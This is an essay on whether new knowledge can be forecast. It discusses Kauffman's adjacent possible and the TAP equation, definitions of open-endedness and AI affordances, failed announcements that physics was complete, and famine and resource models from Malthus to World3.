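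Kauffman's claim that evolution's possibilities cannot be listed in advance is much more convincing about uses than about atoms. A physicist might object that every fish is an arrangement of atoms and the possible arrangements are fixed. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) rejects the usual form of this objection, that a powerful enough computer could derive all of life from the laws of particle physics. The number of arrangements is a practical obstacle, since there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids and the universe has had time to make only a minute fraction of them. But that doesn't rule out a list in principle. A better answer is that "swim bladder" is not a term in physics. Someone reading through the arrangements of atoms would still have to recognize which ones float or hear, and where that would help an animal survive.

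Kauffman's proof that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver is weaker. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or be tied to a stick to make a fishing spear, which can be rented out for 5 percent of the catch. Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that they have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them all. But a computer could print every possible string of letters, shortest first, and any use somebody can describe in English would eventually appear. Nearly all of the printout would be gibberish or false, and the forecaster would still lack a way to pick out the uses that will work before anyone has tried them, which is Campbell's problem again.

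### Tractors, iPads and the adjacent possible

Kauffman applies the argument to technology with a story about the tractor. Engineers mounted a huge engine on one chassis after another, and every chassis broke. Then one engineer noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. Kauffman warns that the story may not be true, though manufacturers do build tractors this way.

His other example comes from a 2011 newspaper report. A man in Tokyo with a tiny apartment, 2,000 books and a new baby scanned his books into his iPad and sold the paper copies. He realized that many of his neighbors had the same problem, and started a business scanning and selling their books for a share of the sales. Apple surely did not design the iPad with this in mind.

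The adjacent possible is Kauffman's term for what people or organisms can reach in one step from what exists now. The scanning business was not one step away in 1990, but it was once Tokyo had people with iPads and small apartments full of books. Every step changes what is one step away, so a forecaster looking several steps ahead has to guess at possibilities that depend on earlier guesses.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple model of this growth, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

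Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 2 to Mₜ

Here Mₜ is the number of kinds of object at step t, and μ is the share that goes out of use at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from those available, and αᵢ is the share of these combinations that produces something new.

If nothing goes out of use and every combination works, two objects make one new object, for a total of three. Three objects give three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Seven objects give 120 combinations, for a total of 127. The next total is 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the one after that is far greater than the number of particles in the observable universe.

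Most combinations are useless, however. Cortês and colleagues note that dogs do not evolve by merging their genome with that of a coffee bean they have chewed. The researchers therefore ran the model with much lower success rates and counted the steps until the number of objects passed ten billion.

| Objects at the start | Share of combinations that work | Share lost per step | Steps to ten billion |
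|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00499 | 504 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Never |

Typically, almost nothing happens for a long time, and then growth explodes. With two objects and a success rate of 1 in 100, a loss of 0.5 percent per step exactly balances the gains. A slightly smaller loss leads to an explosion and a slightly larger one to extinction, so a small error in measuring the loss would reverse the forecast.

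Another version of the model is more worrying for anyone who extends trends. People also improve single objects without combining them, which adds 1 percent per step, and only one combination in a million works. The number of objects grows almost exactly exponentially for about 200 steps. Then, at around 17 objects, combinations start to add more than single improvements do, and the number explodes. Someone extending the trend one step at a time would make about 200 correct forecasts in a row and get almost no warning of the change.

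None of this shows that real technology follows the equation. Economists have applied it to income per person, the variety of manufactured goods and American patents, but many different processes can produce a curve that is flat and then steep. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, gets a similar curve from a model in which innovations spread in waves and sometimes die out. The explosion also depends on what the modeler leaves out. Ageing effects can prevent it in some cases, according to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024). A shortage of inventors to try the combinations presumably could too. Even if the equation were right, it would give the number of new objects but not what they were.

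### Eyes, buttons and butterflies

Evolution sometimes repeats itself. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera eyes independently, a similarity that Longo and colleagues themselves call stunning. There are only a few ways to form a sharp image, so a visitor to the early Earth who understood optics could have predicted that some animals would eventually have lenses. The visitor would have had more trouble predicting details such as the blind spot that vertebrates, but not octopuses, have where the optic nerve passes through the retina.

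Cuttlefish, like fish with swim bladders, control their buoyancy with gas, but they hold it in the chambers of the cuttlebone, which is unrelated to lungs. Someone who knew why things float could have predicted that some sea animals would use gas to do it, though probably not that fish would do it with a breathing organ. Technology has similar cases, such as the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed independently in the 1930s. Forecasters therefore have a reasonable chance of predicting a technology when the need is obvious and physics allows few solutions, but much less chance of foreseeing a need that nobody has yet, such as storing a library on a tablet.

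Large collections can also be predictable when their members are not, as Kauffman accepts. He uses a result about random networks that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved around 1960. If someone has 10,000 buttons and ties randomly chosen pairs together with thread, the largest cluster will contain a few dozen buttons at most after 2,500 threads. After 5,000, one giant cluster begins to form, and by 10,000 it will contain about 8,000 buttons. Someone who knows the theorem can predict that the giant cluster will appear, but not which buttons will be in it. The steady fall in the cost of some technologies may be a similar regularity, if it comes from many small improvements.

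Forecasters can also hold back some probability for "something not on the list," as a participant in the discussion of Deutsch's talk suggested. This completes the sample space, at least formally. During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much to hold back, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and ten of them belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is roughly 10 in 200, or 5 percent.

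So Kauffman goes too far if he means that no probabilities are possible. But the butterfly estimate assumes that the naturalist keeps drawing from the same population, while every invention changes what people can invent next. The estimate should therefore become less reliable the further ahead she applies it. It also doesn't describe the new species. That hardly matters for butterflies, but a 5 percent chance of "some new kind of weapon" could refer to almost any kind of weapon.

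### Novelty and learnability

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a precise definition of a process that keeps producing surprises. In Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, an observer watches a series of artifacts, which could be inventions, scientific papers or strategies in a game. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the artifact that will appear at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The process is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

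- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that however far ahead the observer looks, something later in the series is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions. Both hold if, for example, the error equals the number of years between the forecast and its target.

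| Year of forecast | Error for 2040 | Error for 2050 | Error for 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2035 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 2039 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

The errors increase along each row, as novelty requires, and decrease down each column, as learnability requires. A forecaster can therefore get better at predicting 2040 as it approaches, while more distant years always remain harder to predict. So forecasters can have good records over a few months, and Deutsch can still be right to be pessimistic about the next century. The two conditions do not determine whether one-year-ahead forecasts will improve over the decades. In the table their error stays at 1, but other formulas that meet both conditions make it rise or fall.

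A television showing pure static is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and has nothing more to discover. If it keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, it becomes novel but not learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Science seems to lie between these cases. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student who knows only Newton's mechanics. She would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work would help her with the later work.

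Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn the principles, or for an alien who already knew them all. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, a program that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world, kept producing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. An observer who stopped after two weeks could not have known that it would level off. Human knowledge has been growing for much longer, but that doesn't prove it will grow forever.

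### Whether a computer can find new uses

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied the argument about unlistable uses to artificial intelligence. A general intelligence, they argued, would have to discover new affordances, such as using an engine block as a chassis. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for a possibility of action that surroundings offer, as a chair affords sitting. They argued that an algorithm can work only with the possibilities its programmers have defined, so no algorithm will ever be generally intelligent. Organisms, in their view, can discover new affordances because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things in their surroundings matter to them.

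Jaeger developed the point in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). An algorithm operates in a "small world," where somebody has already defined every problem, while organisms live in a large one, where information is scarce and often misleading and they must work out what is relevant. He concludes there will be no AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) as long as AI systems do not exist in a large world.

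Some engineers take a different view of affordances. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that receive raw sensory data and have to learn for themselves what they can do with their surroundings. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) treats an affordance as something an agent infers from limited information, which sounds much like Jaeger's large world. But an older method supports Jaeger. *What can I do here?* (2020) presents a program that learns affordances from data, but only by picking them from situations and actions that the programmer supplied.

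How much that restriction matters depends on what the programmer supplies. If the basic actions are the letters of the alphabet, a program can describe any use that a person can describe. It must then find the good descriptions, and Campbell's theory suggests generating many and testing them. Hughes and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve computer programs and has found new mathematical results this way. They agree that a model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, but think that adding trial and testing could make it so.

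AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms cannot discover anything really new. Jaeger could answer that mathematics is a small world, where the rules are fixed and a computer can check a proof. Asking an AI system to find an unexpected use for an engine block in a workshop would be a better test of his claim.

Deutsch agrees with Kauffman that nobody can foresee new knowledge, but he rejects this conclusion about computers because a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including the ones in a brain. To defend their conclusion, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would have to show that organisms do something no computer can simulate, or that a simulation of it would not count as intelligence. No known law of nature forbids a generally intelligent algorithm. "No algorithm will ever be generally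 intelligent" is therefore closer to the engineer's claim in 1900 that no fuel could give much more heat than coal, even though it is worded as a limit forecast.

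## Announcements that physics was nearly complete

Kauffman thinks biologists will never have a complete list of life's possibilities. Physicists, though, have several times believed they nearly had a complete list of nature's laws, and some said when they expected to finish it. Enough time has passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

Albert Michelson was an American physicist known for measuring the speed of light. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address he gave at the University of Chicago in July 1894, he said that physicists had probably established most of the "grand underlying principles" of their subject. He expected further advances to come mainly from applying those principles more rigorously, and cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" who expected future truths to be found in the sixth decimal place.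 People who quote these lines often leave out his opening warning that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store.

In 1894 Michelson offered little evidence that the principles were secure. He gave more in his book *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), where he was also less cautious, calling the chance that new discoveries would ever replace the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote." He argued that when a precise measurement seemed to contradict a law, physicists almost always found some further fact that explained it. He cited the irregularities in Uranus's motion that had led to the discovery of Neptune, and the slight excess weight of nitrogen from the air that had led Lord Rayleigh to discover argon. He did not mention Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that Le Verrier had proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's motion.

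By the time the book came out, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck had introduced the quantum. Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes* records that Michelson still expected a single consistent body of knowledge to explain light, electricity and gravitation with the help of the ether, a medium thought to fill all space. Einstein's special theory of relativity did away with the ether two years after the book appeared. In 1927, Michelson wrote that general relativity correctly explained the irregularity in Mercury's orbit.

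Michelson was right about the decimals, though. Mercury's irregularity is 43 seconds of arc per century, during which the planet orbits the Sun about 415 times. That is a discrepancy of roughly 8 parts in 100 million, so the evidence against Newton's theory was in the eighth decimal place. Planck started from precise measurements too. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) describes how experimenters in Berlin confirmed in 1900 that the radiation from hot bodies departed from the accepted formula at low frequencies. Planck heard about this over a Sunday meal on October 7 and presented a new formula on October 19. Michelson correctly forecast where physicists would make discoveries, but he made the mistake of forecasting their content as well when he said they would leave the old laws standing.

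The most famous quotation of this kind is false. The British physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly announced in 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only more precise measurement remained. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that this sentence appears neither in Kelvin's lecture that year nor in any of his other writings. In the lecture, Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. The first was the question of how the Earth could move through the ether, and he called that cloud "very dense." The second concerned the heat that gases absorb. The accepted theory gave a two-atom molecule seven equal shares of energy (three for moving, two for spinning and two for vibrating), but experiments found only about five. Relativity eventually resolved the first problem and quantum theory the second.

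Montambaux checked other quotations. In 1871, James Clerk Maxwell described the opinion that only measurement remained, but he did so to reject it. The story about Planck's teacher Philipp von Jolly has a better source, since Planck recalled in 1924 that Jolly had described physics as nearly complete, with perhaps a speck or a bubble left to examine. But the conversation had taken place about fifty years earlier, and later versions add advice to choose another subject, which isn't in Planck's account.

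### Hawking's even odds

Stephen Hawking asked whether the end was in sight for theoretical physics in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge on April 29, 1980. He meant a theory that would describe all possible observations, have no adjustable numbers, and explain how the universe began. The text in Hawking (1994), *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, contains no odds of finding such a theory, only "cautious optimism" that some of his readers would live to see it. People often say that he gave even odds of finding it by the end of the century, a figure that comes from his own later account. In *The Theory of Everything*, a talk he gave in Toronto in 1998, he said that he had put the chance at 50-50 in 1980.

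Hawking's optimism had some basis. Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg's theory had unified electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, and in 1983 experimenters at the CERN laboratory in Geneva found the heavy particles it predicted. Hawking's candidate for the complete theory was N = 8 supergravity, which included gravity and seemed likely to avoid the infinite quantities that had spoiled earlier attempts. Its 163 kinds of particle were too few to account for all those physicists had observed. Hawking therefore suggested that quarks and many other known particles were made of smaller things, which accelerators might never be powerful enough to reveal.

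Hawking knew that physicists had wrongly predicted the end of physics before. Max Born told visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that physics would be over in six months, but physicists then discovered the neutron and the nuclear forces. Whenever physicists had reached higher energies, they had found another layer of structure: atoms at about 0.03 electronvolts, electrons in atoms at a few electronvolts, protons and neutrons at about a million, and quarks at about a billion. Hawking argued that the layers could not go on forever, because at about 10²⁸ electronvolts, the Planck energy, gravity should make space itself stop being smooth, and there would be nothing smaller to find.

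This is a good reason to expect an end, but it leaves room for much more to be found first. Physicists had been finding a new layer every three or four powers of ten. At that pace there would be about five more before the limit, whereas Hawking hoped for one or two. Neither number is well supported, since the pace of past discoveries is a trend that may not continue.

Physicists lost confidence in supergravity in 1985, although nobody had shown that its infinities failed to cancel. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, recalled an estimate that a good graduate student would need 300 years to do the calculation. Physicists turned to string theory, in which the basic objects are tiny loops rather than points. In 1998, Hawking told an audience in Toronto that he still saw a 50-50 chance of finding a complete theory of physics within twenty years, "but the 20 years begins now," and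 promised to come back and tell them whether physicists had succeeded. Nobody had found such a theory when he died in March 2018.

Two failures at 50-50 prove little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. More worrying, Hawking gave the same odds over the same number of years after his favorite theory had lost its support, so his estimate doesn't seem to have depended much on how the search was going. Times Higher Education reported that he also expected supersymmetry, the idea that every known particle has a partner, to be fundamental to any complete theory, and hoped that CERN's new collider would confirm it. The collider has found no partners so far.

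By 2002 he had changed his mind. String theory and supergravity had turned out to be parts of M-theory, a collection of theories that each work well only under certain conditions. He now suspected that no finite set of principles would describe the universe, and said he was glad that the search would never end.

### Horgan's limit

John Horgan, the science writer who objects to Deutsch's denial of final truth, argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the search for a unified theory would fail because nobody could test the candidates. String theory concerns lengths of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far too small for any experiment he could imagine. He predicted that scientists who kept working on such questions would produce "ironic" science, his term for speculative, untestable work that resembles philosophy or literary criticism.

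The record since then partly supports him. In 2002, Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020, and he won (Horgan, 2025, *The End of Physics?*). Of the big discoveries since 1996, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves confirmed decades-old theories, but the 1998 finding that the universe's expansion is speeding up surprised nearly everyone. Horgan has become more hopeful because he thinks quantum computers might bring theory and experiment together again. He still expects that physics will never explain why we exist, though he says he hopes he is wrong.

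Horgan's claim rests on the experiments people can think of today, although it resembles a limit forecast. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, because nobody could visit them. Within 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its light.

Physicists can also test some theories about energies they cannot reach. The unified theories in Hawking's lecture predicted that a proton should decay after roughly 10³¹ years. Since 30 tonnes of water contain about 10³¹ protons, one of them should decay every year or so. Experimenters have watched tanks holding far more water for decades without confirming any decays, which ruled out the simplest theory of this type. So Horgan has good evidence that testing a unified theory is extremely hard, but to justify "never" he would need a law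 of nature that forbids it.

### Few laws and endless consequences

Michelson, Hawking and Horgan were mainly discussing fundamental laws. There may be only a few such laws, with endless truths following from them, and physics may still set an upper limit on useful technology.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how the first two can go together. It is a toy universe made of a grid of squares, each alive or dead. Its only laws are that, at every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Yet people have built working computers out of its patterns, and it follows from Turing's work that no general procedure can tell which starting patterns will eventually die out. A physicist who lived on the grid could know all its laws and still never finish working out what they allow.

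Our own universe seems similar. Hawking pointed out in 1980 that Paul Dirac's equation for the electron underlies most of physics and all of chemistry, but that physicists could solve it exactly only for hydrogen, the simplest atom. Deutsch made the same point about engineering when he told Naval that Newton's laws help people criticize a bridge's design, but that nobody would think of a suspension bridge just by reading them.

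The known laws of physics do restrict what technology can achieve. A motor that already turns 95 percent of its electricity into motion can improve by only five more percentage points, and a radio message will always take more than a second to reach the Moon. Nick Bostrom's idea of technological maturity, a state in which capabilities are close to the physical maximum, is based on limits of this kind. But the limit on a motor's efficiency doesn't restrict the uses people can think of for motors.

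### Arguments for and against an end

Popper argued that scientists could never know that they had finished. According to Ćirković's summary in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, even a perfect calculator who had the true laws would also need to know that they were complete, and no observation could establish that. This is convincing, but it concerns what people can know about the laws, not how many laws there are. It also means that the failed announcements are weaker evidence than they look. False announcements have been exposed over time, but a correct announcement of a final theory could only be recorded as not yet refuted.

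Popper also compared describing the whole world, including one's own knowledge of it, to drawing a map of a room that contains the map. The map must include a small picture of itself, which must include a smaller one, and so on. Hawking argued similarly in 2002 that physicists and their theories are part of the universe and that storing information takes energy, so a sufficiently detailed model would collapse into a black hole. These are good arguments against a complete description of everything that happens, but they don't show that the laws themselves are endless. A poster stating the laws of physics could hang on a wall in the universe it describes, just as Conway's rules fit in two sentences.

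Hawking's other argument was an analogy with Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. Suppose a set of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic, is free of contradictions, and allows a computer to check proofs based on it. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement that amounts to "nobody can prove this from these axioms." If the axioms proved this statement, they would prove something false. So they don't prove it, and the statement is therefore true.

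So no such set of axioms captures all the truths of arithmetic, and mathematicians will always have something left to prove. But Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that physics needs infinitely many laws, since the Game of Life has the same sort of incompleteness with only a few rules. Hawking admitted that the connection between the theorem and physics is loose. Mathematicians may never prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but anyone with a particular pile of blocks can check whether it divides into two piles that each have a prime number of blocks. The theorem also doesn't show that the remaining truths are worth having, since even trivial sums such as 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 go on without end.

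Nicholas Rescher's argument in *Scientific Progress* (1978) addresses this last problem more directly, because it is about questions that scientists want to answer. He took from Immanuel Kant the idea that every answer raises new questions. Nobody could ask why quarks never appear alone until someone had proposed quarks. This describes the history of science well, but scientists could still run out of questions, or the new ones could become steadily less important. The book argues that each major discovery costs more than the last, so progress slows but never stops.

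*Theories of Everything* (2012) discusses the view that experimental science will run out of discoveries, much as explorers ran out of unknown continents. The comparison is of limited help because geographers knew the size of the globe long before they finished mapping it, whereas physicists don't know how much there is to find. Hawking tried to estimate this with his argument from the Planck energy, but that argument applies only to layers of matter, not to chemistry, medicine or engineering.

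A more general argument starts from the limit on information that Hawking mentioned. The most information a region of space can hold is proportional to the area of its boundary, and for a sphere one metre in radius it is about 10⁷⁰ bits. If people could use only a finite region of space, they could store only a finite amount of knowledge. But all of today's computers together hold well under 10²⁵ bits, so this limit does not help forecast the next thousand years.

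Deutsch's case for endless progress rests on fallibilism. He told Naval that people could be sure of reaching the truth only if their mistakes were limited, for example if nobody could make more than 256 errors in a row. There is no such limit, so there will always be errors that somebody could correct. Freeman Dyson, reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for The New York Review of Books, quoted the two statements in which Deutsch sums up human destiny, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble." The weak point is the step from possible errors to inevitable ones, since a person who can always be mistaken might still happen to be right. Deutsch accepts that there could be a limit, and by his own standard "knowledge will grow forever" would be a prophecy.

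### More researchers for each doubling

Knowledge might also stop growing because discoveries become too expensive, as Rescher's view of costs suggests. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who use a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a roughly constant growth rate. But Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So research productivity has fallen, by about 6.8 percent a year according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries.

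Chips kept improving throughout this period. Bloom and colleagues explain in their working paper that growth continues because the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the decline in research productivity. That decline also depends on measuring progress in doublings. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and going from 2,300 to 4,600 counts the same as going from ten billion to twenty billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Neither measure is wrong, but the decline is in the ability to sustain an exponential trend, which is a demanding standard.

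Later work has disputed the general conclusion. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) finds that the apparent decline in drug research came from errors in measuring how much research companies were doing. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) look separately at whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Using 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms, they find that patents per unit of research have been rising. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity has stayed fairly steady, but firms now grow more slowly than one would expect from their patents. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since firms can patent trivial things. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall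 together.

The figure of 18 is a useful warning about the rate forecasts in the previous sections, whichever side is right. Someone who extended Moore's law in 1975 was also assuming, probably without knowing it, that companies would keep hiring researchers very rapidly. But the figure doesn't show whether there is a last discovery.

### How much depends on "without bound"

Nobody has established that knowledge will grow without bound. Mathematicians have proved that there is no end to mathematical truths, and people will very plausibly always be able to find new uses for things. But nobody knows whether there will always be more fundamental laws to discover, and both Deutsch's optimism and Hawking's in 1980 go beyond the evidence.

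Most of the case against forecasting doesn't depend on the assumption that knowledge grows without bound. Popper's argument requires only that some important new knowledge arrive before the forecast date. Michelson's forecast of 1903 went wrong within two years, and it would have gone just as wrong if physicists were going to complete their subject in 2300. Similarly, someone forecasting the energy supply of 2080 has to consider what people will learn by then, but not whether they will still be learning in a million years.

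Anyone who relies on a final state of science or technology needs a reason to think that one exists, and a second reason if they want to say when people will reach it. Hawking had a fairly good argument that the layers of matter must end somewhere, but it did not help him predict the date.

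## Forecasts of famine and exhausted resources

Most people who forecast famine made the fixed-knowledge assumption. They asked how long the farming techniques of their own day would be enough, though few of them believed that farming had stopped improving. A small model shows how much a forecast depends on this assumption.

### Malthus with rising yields

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that a well-fed population doubles every 25 years, while farmers could at best increase food production by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He assumed Britain had 7 million people and just enough food for them. After a century of unchecked growth, it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

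Malthus allowed for plowing more land and encouraging farmers. Suppose new knowledge also raises the yield per hectare by a fixed percentage every 25 years.

| Years | People (millions) | Millions fed, Malthus's rate | Millions fed, yields also up 25% per period | Millions fed, yields also up 50% per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 33 | 47 |
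| 75 | 56 | 28 | 55 | 95 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 85 | 177 |
| 200 | 1,792 | 63 | 376 | 1,615 |

Food falls behind after 25 years at Malthus's rate, after about 72 years in the next column, and after about 185 years in the last. If yields doubled every 25 years, as the population does, food would never fall behind. The date of the famine therefore depends heavily on a number that Malthus in effect set at zero and could hardly have estimated. Much of the later rise in yields came from synthetic fertilizer and scientific plant breeding, which nobody had in 1798. This is why McDonough uses Malthus's failure to illustrate Popper's argument.

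But slower growth in yields only postpones the shortage, and by the last row Britain has 1.8 billion people. People also began having smaller families. Malthus did not expect the population to reach 112 million, because he thought hunger, disease and delayed marriage would always keep it within the food supply. That was a reasonable description of much of history before him.

### Ehrlich and the new wheat

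Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, was less careful. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programs anyone started. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) also quotes his remark that he would take even money on England not existing in the year 2000. Famines killed large numbers of people in Bangladesh and Ethiopia over the two decades after his book, but nothing happened on the scale he predicted. The same article notes that food supply per person has risen since the 1980s.

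Unlike Malthus, Ehrlich could have made a better forecast had he been better informed, because much of the relevant knowledge already existed. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred short, high-yielding wheat by the early 1960s, and India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich underestimated how fast farmers would adopt the new wheat.

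### World3

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a much more elaborate model, World3, for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Each affects the others. More factories produce more fertilizer and tractors, for example, but also use up ores and pollute the land.

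The "standard run" assumes that past patterns continue. In 1970 the world still has about 95 percent of the resources it had in 1900, enough for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. But industry keeps growing and uses them faster and faster. As the good mines run out, companies spend more of their capital on extraction, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually they cannot replace the factories that wear out. Industry collapses, farming loses its supplies, and the population falls.

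World3 has no general variable for technology. The team said it had to represent each improvement separately because birth control pills, high-yield grains and oil rigs affect such different parts of the system. It included the new grains from the start, allowing yields to reach seven times the 1900 average. It then tested further improvements, most of them starting in 1975.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
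|---|---|
| None | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and a quarter of the new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Shortage of food |
| The same, with land yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later than without birth control |
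| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

Even the last run ends in collapse before 2100. These results are less convincing than they look, because nearly every improvement happens once and then stops, while industry keeps growing.

If the use of a resource grows by 4 percent a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate of use lasts only about 60. Doubling the supply adds only 16 years. Also cutting the material in each product to a quarter extends the total to about 110 years. But if engineers reduced the material needed per unit of output by 4.4 percent every year, total use would shrink by about 0.4 percent a year and the original supply would never quite run out.

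That isn't a realistic forecast either. At that rate each unit of output would need a tenth as much material after 52 years and a hundredth after 105, and there must be a limit to how little copper can go into a motor. But a model with occasional improvements and one with continuous improvements give opposite answers, and nobody in 1972 knew which was closer to the truth. The 2005 version of World3 added a sector in which technology adapts. Modelers still often leave out such adaptation. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), for example, lists technological change arising within the system among its omissions.

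Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* cites *The Limits to Growth* and *The Population Bomb* as cases of treating trends as laws. This is unfair to *The Limits to Growth*, because every growth trend eventually ends in World3, the computer model behind the book. The model instead holds constant the way its quantities affect one another, including people's habits and values.

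### A scenario or a prediction

The MIT team answered such criticism in advance, writing that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction." They compared what the model shows to knowing that a ball thrown upward will come down without knowing how high it will go. The Club of Rome report nevertheless states that without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), the model was meant to explore ideas, but people presented and criticized it as if it were predictive.

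A conditional statement like this is acceptable by Popper's standard if the theory behind it has passed tests. But new knowledge is almost certain to break the condition of "no major change". The team also went further, claiming that collapse follows under any number of technological changes, though they had tried only a handful, all one-off.

World3 also has so many parameters that Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, think it nearly impossible to set them all realistically. According to the paper, the model's defenders answer that most runs end in collapse whatever the settings. But all the runs share the same equations, which weakens this answer. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) similarly argues that the design of the scenarios makes every path of continued growth end in collapse.

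### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with observed data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times found that the standard run matched best. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2005 version of World3: the standard run, one with twice the resources, one with very rapid technical progress, and one in which society deliberately stopped growing. All four matched closely. The closest were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a steep decline, and the one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a moderate decline.

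Branderhorst calls the overall match a testament to the model's accuracy. The model deserves credit for tracking decades of growth, but for several variables the scenarios differ little until after 2020, so the data could not show which ending to expect.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues had a computer repeatedly vary 35 of the model's parameters to bring its output closer to data on population, industry, food and five other quantities. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent. In the refitted model, a shortage of resources causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

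Some of the new settings are strange. The delay before lasting pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 75 percent to 102 percent. The fit for food and human welfare got worse. A closer fit is also weaker evidence than a successful hindcast, because the settings were adjusted to match the same data.

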